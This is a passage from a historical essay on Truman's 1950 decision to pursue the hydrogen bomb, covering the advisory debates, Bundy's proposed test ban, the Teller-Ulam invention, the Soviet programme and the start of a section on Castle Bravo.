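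Truman was in no hurry to reply to Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee. "We'll answer Brien in due course," he said, "after we've made up our own minds." The remark comes from R. Gordon Arneson, who handled atomic energy for Acheson and published his recollections in the Foreign Service Journal (1969). Arneson thought outsiders had exaggerated the influence of McMahon and Strauss. But Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, describes McMahon's "not very subtle hints" to the White House that Congress might react badly if he did not get a crash programme.

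Strauss meanwhile lobbied Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. Johnson had orders to cut military spending and did not welcome an expensive new weapon. According to Arneson, Johnson avoided the dilemma for a while by doubting that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Strauss never took his case to the State Department, although Acheson's view proved very important.

The GAC reviewed its advice in early December. Oppenheimer reported that no member wished to change his view, but not all the papers that members attached were consistent with this. Oliver Buckley, who had signed the majority's call for an unqualified commitment not to develop the weapon, now thought that the United States should not publicly forswear research on fusion weapons. He wanted a careful study of their design, delivery and effects instead of what he called a "hysterical all-out development".

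These papers went to the AEC, as the law intended. The opponents could still reach the President through Lilienthal, who saw Truman several times that winter. But Lilienthal was exhausted and had submitted his resignation on 7 November, two days before he delivered the memorandum, though he kept postponing his departure to see the question through. Hewlett and Duncan also blame him for treating the Super so much as a moral issue that he became less open to discussion.

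### The Special Committee

On 19 November Truman asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him on whether and how the United States should develop the Super, and possibly produce it. His naval aide, Admiral Robert Dennison, had suggested that the three men consult a staff including Kennan, Oppenheimer and Conant, but they got a working group of departmental officials instead. Bundy finds it hard not to conclude that somebody wanted "a safer, more controllable process". He gives no direct evidence of this, and a group drawn from the departments was the usual arrangement.

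The working group did not examine the military case well. Robert LeBaron, Johnson's representative, asked the AEC for technical data but supplied almost nothing on how the services would use the weapon. Fine, for the AEC, calculated that new reactors for tritium might cost $150 million just to supply tests by 1952. He also found that unless Supers were very large, they would destroy little more area than the fission bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. John Manley of Los Alamos, the GAC's secretary and a member of the working group, wrote a 23-page analysis of the bomb's military worth because the Pentagon had not produced one.

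The Defense Department's first draft, which arrived in December, did little more than repeat the Joint Chiefs' conclusions from a month before. Defense eventually named some targets, including troop concentrations and airfields too large for fission bombs to put out of action, and argued that a bigger explosion would make up for poor aim. But on 2 February, two days after Truman's announcement, LeBaron told the commissioners that the military had still not established a requirement for a hydrogen bomb. He was waiting for an analysis of its cost.

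The three members met for the first time on 22 December, in Acheson's office. Lilienthal said that the fundamental issue was international control of atomic energy. Johnson replied that his department could consider giving up the Super only if the Soviet Union accepted such control. He and LeBaron said the decision was a technical matter that did not necessarily bear on broader questions, which Johnson called "the philosophy". Lilienthal lost his temper and told them that the whole course of mankind was tied to the decision.

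The meeting settled nothing, and Bundy writes that it convinced Acheson to keep Johnson and Lilienthal apart until he had a recommendation both could sign. This was probably the only way to get one, but it meant that the three people Truman had asked to consider the question together met only once more, on the morning he decided.

Acheson's department was also divided. Kennan wrote a very long memorandum arguing that the United States should not pursue the Super until it had decided what nuclear weapons were for. He doubted that the Soviet Union would build one if America did not. Arneson says that Acheson received this paper on 15 December and flatly rejected it, while Bundy says that Kennan's argument did not reach Acheson until Truman had made up his mind. They may both be right if they are describing different versions of the memorandum, since Kennan told Lilienthal in the second half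 of December that he had a draft to discuss with Acheson.

Paul Nitze, who was about to succeed Kennan, wrote the reply. He accepted that the world would probably be better off if hydrogen bombs proved impossible, and that American work on them would probably speed up Soviet work. But if they were possible, he argued, the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union was already trying to build them, and must not let it get ahead. America should therefore find out whether the bomb would work. Nitze was candid about the drawbacks of an arms race, but he treated a Soviet lead as intolerable without showing why the existing stockpile of fission bombs would fail to deter an attack, as the GAC had relied on it to do.

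After thinking it over at Christmas, Acheson sided with Nitze, but he also wanted a review of the country's whole military position, including its weak conventional forces. Arneson then drafted a paper for the committee. He wrote that the bomb had at least an even chance of working and recommended an accelerated effort to find out, leaving production for later. He also warned that if a test succeeded, the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon would be "virtually irresistible". Acheson therefore knew that approving the research would probably lead to building the bomb.

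### The paper that reached Truman first

On 13 January 1950, General Bradley sent Johnson the Joint Chiefs' reply to the GAC's December statement. The Chiefs saw no need for a crash programme. They wanted the AEC to determine at once whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, while the services studied how to deliver it and made some plans for production. They also opposed any renunciation of the bomb and called it folly to think that one weapon could be more moral than another in war.

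Johnson sent the Joint Chiefs' paper to Truman without going through the other two members of the Special Committee, as Oxford University Press notes on its blog. Truman had not formally decided, but by 19 January he had let Acheson, the committee's chairman, know that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense" and that he hoped for an early report. The committee's members did not receive Arneson's draft until 24 January.

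When Lilienthal received a copy of the Joint Chiefs' paper on 20 January, he asked permission to show it to Oppenheimer and the GAC. He was told on 23 January that Truman regarded it as "confidential advice to the President", and that he could probably show it to his fellow commissioners but to nobody else. The GAC's members had no chance to reply to a critique of their own advice. Yet Bradley and LeBaron had summarised the same paper for McMahon's committee on 20 January, with Johnson's encouragement. There was no security reason to treat the GAC differently, because its members had clearances and already knew far more about the bomb than the senators did.

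### The story gets out

Truman's effort to keep the question secret had nearly failed at the start. On 1 November Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado mentioned the Super on a New York television programme while complaining about scientists who leaked secrets. Nobody in Washington seems to have noticed until 18 November, when *The Washington Post* reported his remark. Truman called in McMahon and the Attorney General and told them to stop the leaks.

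The silence lasted until mid-January, when the radio commentator Drew Pearson, the columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop, and James Reston of *The New York Times* described the debate. Reston's article of 17 January was fairly accurate and made the front page. Truman was furious at the Alsops, whom he called "the sop sisters", and began to press for a quick decision.

Congress was pressing too. McMahon could have had his committee recommend the bomb on the day of its 20 January hearing, but he thought this would look bad when only military witnesses had appeared. The commissioners testified on 27 January, and a congressman asked each of them where he stood. Smyth answered that he had opposed going ahead "at that time", meaning in November. Neither he nor Pike would give his current view. That afternoon Truman told reporters that he would say nothing about the subject until he had decided, which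 confirmed that a decision was pending. McMahon's committee planned to finish its recommendation on the afternoon of 31 January.

The newspapers had the story for about two weeks, and a few prominent people took sides, but nobody outside the government had the facts needed to argue about it properly. The publicity made Truman hurry, but the public discussion was too slight for him to get any advice from it. Two accounts of this period are therefore not quite right. Hewlett and Duncan write that thoughtful deliberation was impossible by then in "the blinding glare of public opinion", and Bundy says there was no public discussion at all, "careful or irresponsible".

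On 27 January a British diplomat privately told the State Department that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the Super at Los Alamos, had confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Arneson remembered that everyone at the committee's last meeting had this at the back of their minds. He cannot have been right about everyone, since the AEC's commissioners heard about Fuchs only on 2 February. Bundy judges that the confession came too late to influence Truman, which seems correct because Truman had already called the Joint Chiefs' position sensible.

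### The morning of 31 January

The Special Committee met at eleven o'clock in the old State Department building next to the White House. To save time, Acheson read only the conclusions of Arneson's paper. Johnson asked him to remove the clause that committed Truman to deferring any decision on production until the AEC knew whether the bomb would work, and Acheson agreed. They also shortened the public statement and decided to issue it as a press handout so Truman would not have to announce it in person.

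Lilienthal then asked to make a statement. He said that the United States had come to rely completely on weapons of mass destruction, and that the government should examine that policy before it added a new weapon. Morality and international control were no longer at the centre of his case. Acheson found little to disagree with, but said that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. Johnson added that they had to protect the President. Lilienthal signed the recommendations along with the other two. One recommendation called for the State and Defense Departments to review national strategy, which gave him part of what he wanted, though only after the decision.

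Johnson, Acheson and Lilienthal used an appointment that Johnson already had with Truman at 12:30. They went in at about 12:35 with two National Security Council officials and left before 12:45. Lilienthal timed the meeting at seven minutes. Acheson handed over the recommendations and said that Lilienthal had something to add. Lilienthal began to explain that the announcement would confirm atomic weapons as the nation's first line of defence, but Truman cut him off. According to Bundy, Truman did not read the supporting analysis.

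There are several versions of what Truman said.

| What Truman said | Who reports it | How close the source was |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should never use these weapons, but Soviet behaviour left no choice except to make them | Hewlett and Duncan, in paraphrase | Probably from Lilienthal, who was in the room |
| A quiet examination would have been possible if Senator Johnson had not spoken; now he had to go ahead | Hewlett and Duncan, in paraphrase | Probably from Lilienthal |
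| "Can the Russians do it?" and, when everyone nodded, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." | Arneson, whom Bundy quotes | Second-hand; he probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards |
| "What the hell are we waiting for?" | Oxford University Press's blog | Origin unclear |

The exchange about the Russians is the neatest version and the one people usually quote. Arneson was not among the people Truman received, so the wording may not be exact. But the first and third versions agree that Truman believed the Soviet Union left him no choice. The second adds that he also felt pushed by publicity at home, which the famous exchange leaves out.

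Lilienthal then told the members of the GAC, who happened to be meeting in Washington that afternoon, about the decision. Some of them thought they should resign. He urged them not to leave so quickly that people would take it as a protest. They had to keep silent while the rest of the country began to argue about the bomb.

### What Truman ordered in January and in March

The public announcement was deliberately dull. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had told the AEC to continue work on every kind of atomic weapon, including "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". *The New York Times* reported more plainly the next morning, in a four-column headline, that Truman had ordered the hydrogen bomb built.

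In his letter to Lilienthal of the same day, Truman told the AEC to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, but he did not order anyone to manufacture hydrogen bombs. After Johnson's deletion, the letter did not contain a promise to wait either. Foster, as acting Secretary of Defense, later reminded his colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that the AEC and the Defense Department were to set the scale and speed of the work jointly, and that the services were to develop the bomb's casing and the means of delivering it at the same time.

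After the news about Fuchs, two generals assessed what he could have told the Soviet Union and concluded that the information might have helped it a great deal. On 24 February Johnson, with the support of the Joint Chiefs, asked Truman for an "all-out program". Smyth, who had taken Lilienthal's place in these discussions, replied that he knew of no recent intelligence that justified a change, and that nobody had suggested a way to go faster.

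The Special Committee reported again on 9 March, and Truman approved its report the next day. In this secret order, he declared the work to be of the highest urgency, approved a test of thermonuclear principles and told the AEC to prepare to produce the bomb's materials in quantity, above all tritium. The order led to five large new reactors on the Savannah River. The committee acknowledged that the tests could not come any sooner and might fail, but noted that the new plants could make material for fission bombs if the tests failed.

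Arneson's paper had predicted that a successful test would make production almost impossible to resist. Preparations for production actually began less than six weeks after the January decision, more than two years before the first full-scale explosion. When they began, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, thought that the people starting work on the atomic bomb in 1940 had been more confident of success than his own staff were.

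### Whether Truman overruled the scientists

Truman went against the GAC, whose report he had received with the AEC's memorandum. But the GAC's job was to advise the AEC, and other eminent scientists disagreed with it. Lawrence, Alvarez, Teller and Karl Compton all wanted the bomb. So did Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered deuterium. In a New York speech on 27 January, reported in Time, he said he was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build it, but that losing the arms race on purpose would mean losing the country's liberties.

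The AEC's majority against the bomb had also faded by the end of January. Smyth told McMahon's committee that he had been right to oppose the bomb in November, but neither he nor Pike would say that he still opposed it. Lilienthal disagreed with the recommendation to proceed, and Truman knew he did, but Lilienthal had signed it. So when Truman decided, nobody with a formal duty to advise him was formally advising against proceeding.

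Truman also had a better claim to decide than anyone in the ignition case. Voters had elected him in 1948, the Atomic Energy Act gave him the final say over the production of weapons, and he told reporters that the decision was his alone. But an election is a weak check on a choice voters do not know about. Nobody had asked them about the Super in 1948, and Truman tried to settle the matter before they could discuss it.

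### The historians' verdicts

Arneson insisted that the proper officials had reached the decision "in an orderly way". He had an interest in saying so, having drafted the central paper himself, but he was partly right. Truman took nearly three months to decide and heard from the AEC, the GAC, the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and Congress. But Johnson had largely settled the outcome through his private channel to Truman before this process was finished.

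Bundy thought that Truman gave the right answer to a question his advisers had made "too simple and sharp". They offered him a choice between racing ahead and falling behind, and left out other possibilities, including an agreement not to test. Bundy's harshest charge was that handing the matter to three officials was an "abdication of responsibility", because a president has to understand nuclear questions for himself. The better evidence for this charge is that Truman asked the committee to report quickly but never asked for a better report. The seven-minute meeting is not good evidence, since he had known about the issue since October and could have thought about it at any time.

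Some historians doubt that the process mattered much. Barton Bernstein argued in the Foreign Service Journal (1983) that Truman's own inclinations made the outcome virtually inevitable. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but concludes that he had little doubt about what he would have to do. Hewlett and Duncan go further, saying that by 31 January the Special Committee's only remaining function was to prepare a record supporting "the only decision possible".

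That argument is persuasive about the last week of January but less so about November. McMahon could threaten Truman with trouble in Congress, but he could not give the order. In November the AEC was against the bomb, Acheson was undecided and the Joint Chiefs had only begun to say what they wanted it for. If Truman had been leaning against the bomb, he would have had respectable support. The outcome was likely from the start mainly because he distrusted the Soviet Union, as did nearly everyone around him.

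David Rosenberg's 1979 study, which Bundy recommends, concentrates on the role of the military. Events in January support that emphasis, since the Joint Chiefs' paper was what won Truman over. But the Chiefs persuaded him with a general argument about falling behind. They had not worked out what the weapon was for, as one of their representatives admitted after the decision.

Warner Schilling, a political scientist at Columbia University, interviewed many of the participants in the 1950s. He and Ken Young later used more than sixty such interviews in their book *Super Bomb*. According to Columbia News, the book traces the conflict to the distinct interests of the AEC, Los Alamos, the Pentagon, the State Department, Congress and the White House. Those interests explain a good deal, including the Pentagon's reluctance to share its estimates, but they explain less about why the commissioners,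 who all belonged to the AEC, split three to two, or why Smyth and Lawrence, two physicists with long experience of the bomb programme, came to opposite conclusions.

Schilling argued in his best-known article, subtitled "How to Decide without Actually Choosing" (1961), that Truman took the smallest step that would satisfy his divided advisers and put off the harder choices. The January order fits this description well, since it covered only feasibility and gave Lilienthal his review of strategy. But that review became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which called for a large build-up of atomic and conventional forces, and the March order went out before the review was finished. Smyth had warned Truman in November that a decision against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

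## The unexplored test ban, the 1952 proposal for delay and the Soviet programme

Among the possibilities that Truman's advisers left out, Bundy was most interested in an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test a hydrogen bomb. In his 1982 essay for The New York Review of Books, he developed the pledge suggested by Fermi and Rabi into a definite proposal and asked why nobody in the government had done so at the time.

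### A ban that needed no inspectors

No government could safely rely on an untested hydrogen bomb in a war. A full-sized test would throw radioactive debris into the upper atmosphere, where aircraft could collect it far from the country responsible, as they had after the first Soviet fission test. If the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test, each could therefore check the other's compliance from outside its borders.

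Inspection had been a major obstacle to earlier agreements. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan increasingly sharply. Bundy's ban would not have required foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. It would also have allowed both countries to continue theoretical research, so neither would have had to start from nothing if the other broke the ban.

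The offer would have held the United States back very little in January 1950, because Los Alamos had no hydrogen bomb to test. The laboratory first experimented with fusion explosions in the spring of 1951 and set off the first large one in November 1952. Truman could have proposed the ban and waited a year for an answer with almost no delay to the programme, as long as the calculations continued.

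It would have been harder to decide which tests to ban. Bundy wanted to prohibit any explosion that involved fusion and was large enough to affect the atmosphere beyond a country's borders. That would have included the booster, which the GAC supported, a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel. To exempt boosters, the negotiators would have had to agree on how much fusion to allow. A limit on total yield would have been simpler, but it would have allowed very large fission bombs. In November 1952 the United States tested one of 500 kilotons, more than thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

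Detection would probably have worked. The Soviet Union first tested a device with a substantial amount of fusion fuel on 12 August 1953. Eight days later Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC, announced that the explosion had involved both fission and fusion (quoted in Galison and Bernstein).

Bundy also pointed to the 1963 treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and did not require inspectors. According to Burr and Montford (2003), the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it after years of trying to agree on a complete ban. The treaty shows that a later Soviet government would accept this kind of verification. But it restricted its signatories much less than a ban in 1950 would have, since all three already had hydrogen bombs and could keep testing underground.

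### Why nobody developed the idea

Secrecy is the simplest of Bundy's explanations. GAC members kept quiet about their advice, and he found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to say more about theirs. The physicists who wanted the bomb had a powerful senator and much of the Pentagon on their side, while the test ban had no lobby.

The Special Committee's staff could have studied a test ban, but its members kept to the concerns of the departments that had sent them. No single department covered the subject, and studying it would have meant combining what physicists knew about untested weapons, what the military knew about collecting debris and what diplomats knew about Soviet objections to inspection.

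Personal hostility further narrowed the options considered. Bundy thinks the lobbying of Lawrence, Teller and Strauss so disgusted Oppenheimer that he came to oppose the Super outright within ten days of writing that the country had to explore it. Lilienthal, who considered Strauss a dirty fighter, did not look for a middle ground either. Bundy admits that he is guessing about Oppenheimer, who later became his friend. Conant's influence explains Oppenheimer's change of position at least as well.

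Bundy gives the most weight to distrust of the Soviet Union. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all shaped the American plan of 1946, then saw the Soviet Union reject it. In the autumn of 1949 Oppenheimer warned Kennan that a less strict plan would cause too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. Bundy wonders whether Oppenheimer opposed the hydrogen bomb altogether because he thought only a blunt argument could succeed.

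If Oppenheimer's warning was correct, more openness and a better staff would not have been enough. The ban did not involve inspectors, which might have made it acceptable to the Soviet government but made it hard to win support for it in Washington.

After Truman's announcement, some of the bomb's opponents, a group of twelve physicists led by Bethe, publicly asked the United States to promise not to use such weapons first. Bundy thinks this drew attention away from the test ban, which was more urgent. Governments could make such a promise at any time, but a test ban could keep the bomb from existing only if they agreed to it before the first test.

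### What Teller and Ulam changed

For a year after Truman's decision, it seemed that the hydrogen bomb might be impossible. In 1950 Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett recalculated how much tritium the Super would need to ignite, and found that Teller's group had assumed far too little. The neutrons a reactor needed to make one kilogram of tritium could instead make about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for more than a dozen fission bombs (Hirsch and Mathews, *The H-Bomb*, 1990). In November Gordon Dean, who now chaired the AEC, told the Joint Committee that the country might have to give up 100 or 150 fission bombs to get one hydrogen bomb.

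Fermi and Ulam then calculated whether deuterium would keep burning once something had ignited it. They found that it probably would not, because the fuel would lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. LA-602 explains in the same way why air does not burn. Fermi and Ulam thought the design might do better if deuterium's cross sections were two or three times larger, but new measurements by the physicist James Tuck gave smaller values. In a secret 1952 history, Bethe said that every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong.

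Bethe later told Hirsch and Mathews that Ulam and Fermi could have done these calculations before January 1950, because the data already existed. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment behind Tuck's measurements, said the measurements could also have been made by then. Truman could therefore have asked for better calculations before ordering a larger programme, but this option also went unexplored. The calculations would have discredited the design his advisers were arguing about, but they might also have ended the research too soon, since Bethe thought such results would have made nearly every scientist give up.

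Ulam and Teller found a workable design early in 1951. Ulam had been trying to improve fission bombs when he thought of using the shock wave from one to compress a separate store of fusion fuel. Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation instead, and on 9 March they described both methods in a secret report. The United States built Teller's version. X-rays from the fission bomb travel ahead of the blast and deliver their energy around the fusion fuel. This compresses the fuel to a density that chemical explosives could not produce, and then it ignites.

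High density overcomes the problem Teller had been unable to solve since 1942. Closely packed nuclei collide more often, so the fuel burns faster. The dense fuel also takes up less space, so less energy goes into filling that space with radiation. The new bomb did not need large amounts of tritium either.

The idea owed something to luck. Los Alamos was already preparing a test called George, in which radiation from a large fission bomb would compress and heat a small quantity of deuterium and tritium. The laboratory had considered two other ways of transferring the energy, and Bethe called its choice of radiation "largely accidental". George worked in May 1951, as everyone expected; one physicist compared it to lighting a match with a blast furnace. But Teller had seen in its design a use for radiation that he could extend to a much larger bomb.

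The invention also changed people's minds. Oppenheimer supported the new approach when the AEC and its advisers met at Princeton in June 1951, and he later called it "technically sweet". He said when scientists see something like that, they go ahead and build it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. Bethe, who had said he would help if the Soviet Union might get the bomb first, joined the project.

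Bethe and Teller disagreed about whether the discovery had been likely. Bethe thought it resulted from a series of accidents that Soviet scientists would be very unlikely to repeat. Teller thought it followed naturally from earlier work, and that with more effort Los Alamos might have found it in 1946 or 1947. Both had a stake in the question, because Teller had complained that the laboratory was too slow and Bethe was defending it. If Bethe was right, American restraint might have delayed a Soviet hydrogen bomb for many years.

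### Vannevar Bush and the Mike test

Los Alamos planned to test the new design on 1 November 1952 at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, under the code name Mike. In the spring of that year, Acheson set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, whose members included Vannevar Bush, Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. Bundy was the panel's executive secretary, so he was not neutral when he wrote about the test ban thirty years later.

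On 6 May, Bush suggested telling the Soviet Union that the United States would not test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). The Americans would not need to inspect Soviet territory to find out whether the Soviet Union kept its word. Bush stressed that this was only an example of the kind of arrangement they might try.

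John Ferguson, a State Department planner, doubted that the proposed test ban would be useful. The United States was telling the United Nations that no disarmament agreement could work without disclosure and verification, and an agreement without inspectors might suggest that these were unnecessary. Ferguson was right that the proposal would weaken the American negotiating position, but that position was meant to obtain agreements that the United States could check, and it could check a test ban from a distance.

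Dulles made two proposals of his own. Each side could let a neutral commission inspect one factory or arms installation, or each could invite the other to its next atomic test. The meeting agreed that officials should consider all three proposals carefully. The panel then went further than Acheson had expected. Galison and Bernstein write that it tried to prevent the Mike test and ban thermonuclear testing, arguing that America would be safer if nobody could develop the hydrogen bomb.

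Bush and Oppenheimer also had a technical reason to wait. Debris from Mike would drift around the world, and Soviet scientists could analyse it. Bush thought the test would help the Soviet programme, and Oppenheimer recalled that the panel expected the Soviets to "get a lot of information out of it". Oppenheimer's opposition to the test became part of the case against him at his security hearing in 1954.

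Bush took his argument to Acheson but not to Truman. Acheson would not try to change the plan. He thought it had too much technical success and political support behind it to stop, and Bundy thinks he was almost certainly right about that. The Pentagon wanted to go faster. As acting Secretary of Defense, Foster had argued that the United States had to assume the Soviets might be equally far along. He thought it would be disastrous if they were the first to have about 100 deliverable hydrogen bombs. The Soviets were about three years behind, but nobody in Washington could prove it.

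The panel was working during the Korean War, and Nitze told its members that no agreement to limit arms could take effect without some kind of settlement there. Even Smyth, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, was now thinking about how to exploit the test psychologically.

Others, including Bethe, wanted a shorter delay because the test would come three days before the presidential election. Bethe wrote to Dean about it in September. Historians disagree about how Truman reacted. Bundy says Truman thought waiting would let politics affect national security. Galison and Bernstein say he tried to arrange a brief delay but failed because the AEC's advisers thought it too wasteful. Both accounts may be right if Truman hoped for a delay but did not want to order one. Bundy is clear that nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of a ban.

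Mike exploded on schedule with a yield of about 10 megatons. It was an experiment and not a usable weapon. With its refrigeration equipment it weighed at least 164,000 pounds, according to the figures in *"Mike" Device is Tested*, and no aircraft could have carried it. A few months' delay would not have weakened the United States in the short run, but it would have postponed the information designers needed to make a smaller bomb.

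### The Soviet hydrogen bomb

Soviet interest in fusion was almost as old as the Soviet bomb programme. In the autumn of 1945 the physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote about it to Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, according to *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. In June 1948 the government ordered theoretical work on a hydrogen bomb. A group that included the young physicist Andrei Sakharov took up the problem, and within months he came up with his own design.

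The work therefore began well before Truman's decision, but it became more urgent at about the same time as the American programme. The Nuclear Museum's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes this change to the first successful Soviet atomic bomb test in August 1949. The Soviet government ordered the construction of the hydrogen bomb in late February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have hastened that order, but Soviet scientists already had a design to work on.

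Fuchs gave the Soviet Union less help than many Americans feared. He had attended the April 1946 conference on the Super at Los Alamos, and what he learned there was mostly wrong. Bethe wrote in 1952 that if the Soviets had relied on it, they must have failed in the same way as the Americans. Some of them did, and one group kept working on a version of the old Super until 1954.

Bethe's judgement needs one correction. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1997) reports that in March 1948 Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a further description of the Super, in which radiation compressed a small amount of fuel to start the reaction. This was one ingredient of the Teller-Ulam design, but it fell well short of the full design. The Americans had known the same idea since 1946 and took five years to get from it to Teller-Ulam.

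| Date | Country | Test | Yield | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | United States | George | About 225 kilotons | Fission bomb that ignited a small amount of fusion fuel |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | About 10 megatons | First Teller-Ulam device; too heavy to deliver |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 kilotons | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | "Joe 4" | About 400 kilotons | Sakharov's layered design |
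| 1 March 1954 | United States | Castle Bravo | 15 megatons | Teller-Ulam bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | About 1.6 megatons | First Soviet two-stage bomb |

Sakharov's first design, which the Americans called Joe 4 after Stalin, surrounded a fission bomb with layers of uranium and fusion fuel. It worked, but it could not be made arbitrarily powerful, as a Teller-Ulam bomb could. Its fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid that needs no refrigeration, so it could have been turned into a practical weapon more easily than Mike. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb of the Teller-Ulam type in 1955. *The extraordinarily beautiful physical principle of thermonuclear charge design* (Goncharov, 2005) identifies it as the first Soviet two-stage device, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel.

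How the Soviets arrived at that principle matters for judging Bush's proposal. Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Soviets may have learned it from Mike. Very dense fusion fuel produces an unusual mixture of isotopes, and a skilled chemist who found this mixture in the debris could infer that something had compressed the fuel. Bethe thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. The United States gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and they did learn the principle in this way.

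The article prompted replies from veterans of the Soviet programme, among them Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov (1996), in *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb*. Sakharov's *Memoirs* (1990) are strong evidence against the theory. He recalled that he and a colleague collected boxes of fresh snow after the Mike test, hoping to find traces of it, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Bush's worry about the debris was reasonable, but it did not come true unless another Soviet laboratory managed to analyse a sample.

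Soviet physicists probably worked out the principle for themselves in early 1954. If so, Bethe overestimated how much the American discovery depended on luck. But the Soviet physicists had the great advantage of knowing, from the size of the American explosions, that a much better design existed.

### Whether Stalin would have agreed

Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb programme, understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have made them give it up. He thought they would have seen an American decision to stop as either a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and carried on in both cases. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated American restraint.

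Sakharov did not witness Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from working on it and had become one of the Soviet government's best-known critics, so he had no motive to defend American policy. His judgement is strong evidence against the GAC majority's hope of leading by example.

It is weaker evidence against a test ban. Under a ban Stalin would have had to give something up publicly in exchange for an American promise, and if he had cheated, the first big explosion would have exposed him. He might well have refused, or signed and gone on preparing. Bundy did not claim that Stalin would have accepted promptly. But if Stalin had refused in 1950, the United States would have been in about the same position as it was without asking, and would have had a better claim to have tried to reach an agreement.

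A ban might also have made a difference even if it lasted only a few years. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before Joe 4, and his successors would have had to decide whether to break his agreement. An offer carried more risk by 1952, when Bush made his proposal, because the Americans had a device almost ready and would have been giving up a lead while they waited for an answer.

### Whether the United States could have waited

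Strauss believed that Truman had decided "in the very nick of time". He argued that if the United States had begun work only after a successful Soviet test, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up. The first Soviet fusion test came less than a year after Mike, which seemed to show how narrow the American lead had been.

But Joe 4's yield was only about one twenty-fifth of Mike's, and probably smaller than that of King, the fission bomb the United States had tested two weeks after Mike. York therefore compared Mike with the Soviet test of November 1955, which came three years later. He then asked what would have happened if the United States had followed the GAC's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the American example.

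In what York called the worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested their big bomb in November 1955, as they actually did. The Americans would have detected Joe 4 in August 1953 and started a crash programme. At the speed of the real programme, they would have tested their equivalent of Mike in April 1956, five months after the Soviets. York thought they would probably have been quicker, because they would have had better computers and the results of booster tests, and might have succeeded as early as September 1955.

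York did not think a gap of a few months either way would have mattered. A country needs several years to turn a successful test into a large number of weapons, and the United States had more factories for making them. It would also have had its large stock of fission bombs, including some of 500 kilotons if it wanted them. In the case York considered most probable, the Soviets would not have tested their big bomb until 1957 or 1958, because there would have been no Mike test to prompt them.

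York's dates are less certain than his conclusion. He assumed that Americans starting in 1953 would have found the Teller-Ulam design as quickly as they actually did, even though the discovery grew partly out of the George test, which the United States would not have carried out if it had followed the GAC's advice. He also assumed that the Soviets would probably have taken years longer without an American example. Both may be true, but the first assumption suggests that the design was easy to find and the second that it was hard. If the Americans had been unlucky, the Soviet Union might have had a monopoly for a few years instead of a few months.

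Even then, Strauss's conclusion would follow only if the Soviet Union could have used the monopoly to attack or blackmail a country with a much larger stock of fission bombs. Strauss did not show that it could. He was also hard to reassure. In December 1952, a month after Mike, he told the Joint Committee's staff that the test did not prove America had any lead. In early August 1953 he correctly suspected that a Soviet fusion test was near, but he misjudged how much it would matter.

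York also thought waiting might have helped, because Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev might have agreed not to build the big bomb if nobody had invented it before they were in power. He put the chance at much less than even but thought it worth a small risk. Eisenhower's record gives this idea only limited support. In the spring of 1954 he seriously considered proposing a pause in testing, but he dropped the idea in June when the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Chiefs and Strauss opposed it.

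Bundy accepted York's technical case and called Strauss's view "almost surely nonsense". But he thought no president could have avoided very heavy political damage if the United States had held back alone and the Soviet Union had then appeared to break through. To defend himself, the president would have had to explain that Joe 4 was smaller than the largest American fission bomb and that the American stockpile was far bigger than the Soviet one, but the government kept secret the figures that would have proved both points.

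## Castle Bravo and the chance that a safety calculation is wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with more than twice the force its designers expected, and fallout reached islands where people were living. Ord treats the designers' mistake as evidence about the earlier calculation that a bomb could not ignite the air. He argues that if physicists at Los Alamos could be badly wrong about fusion in 1954, they could have been wrong about it in 1945, though he does not point to an error in the earlier calculation.

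### The mistake about lithium-7

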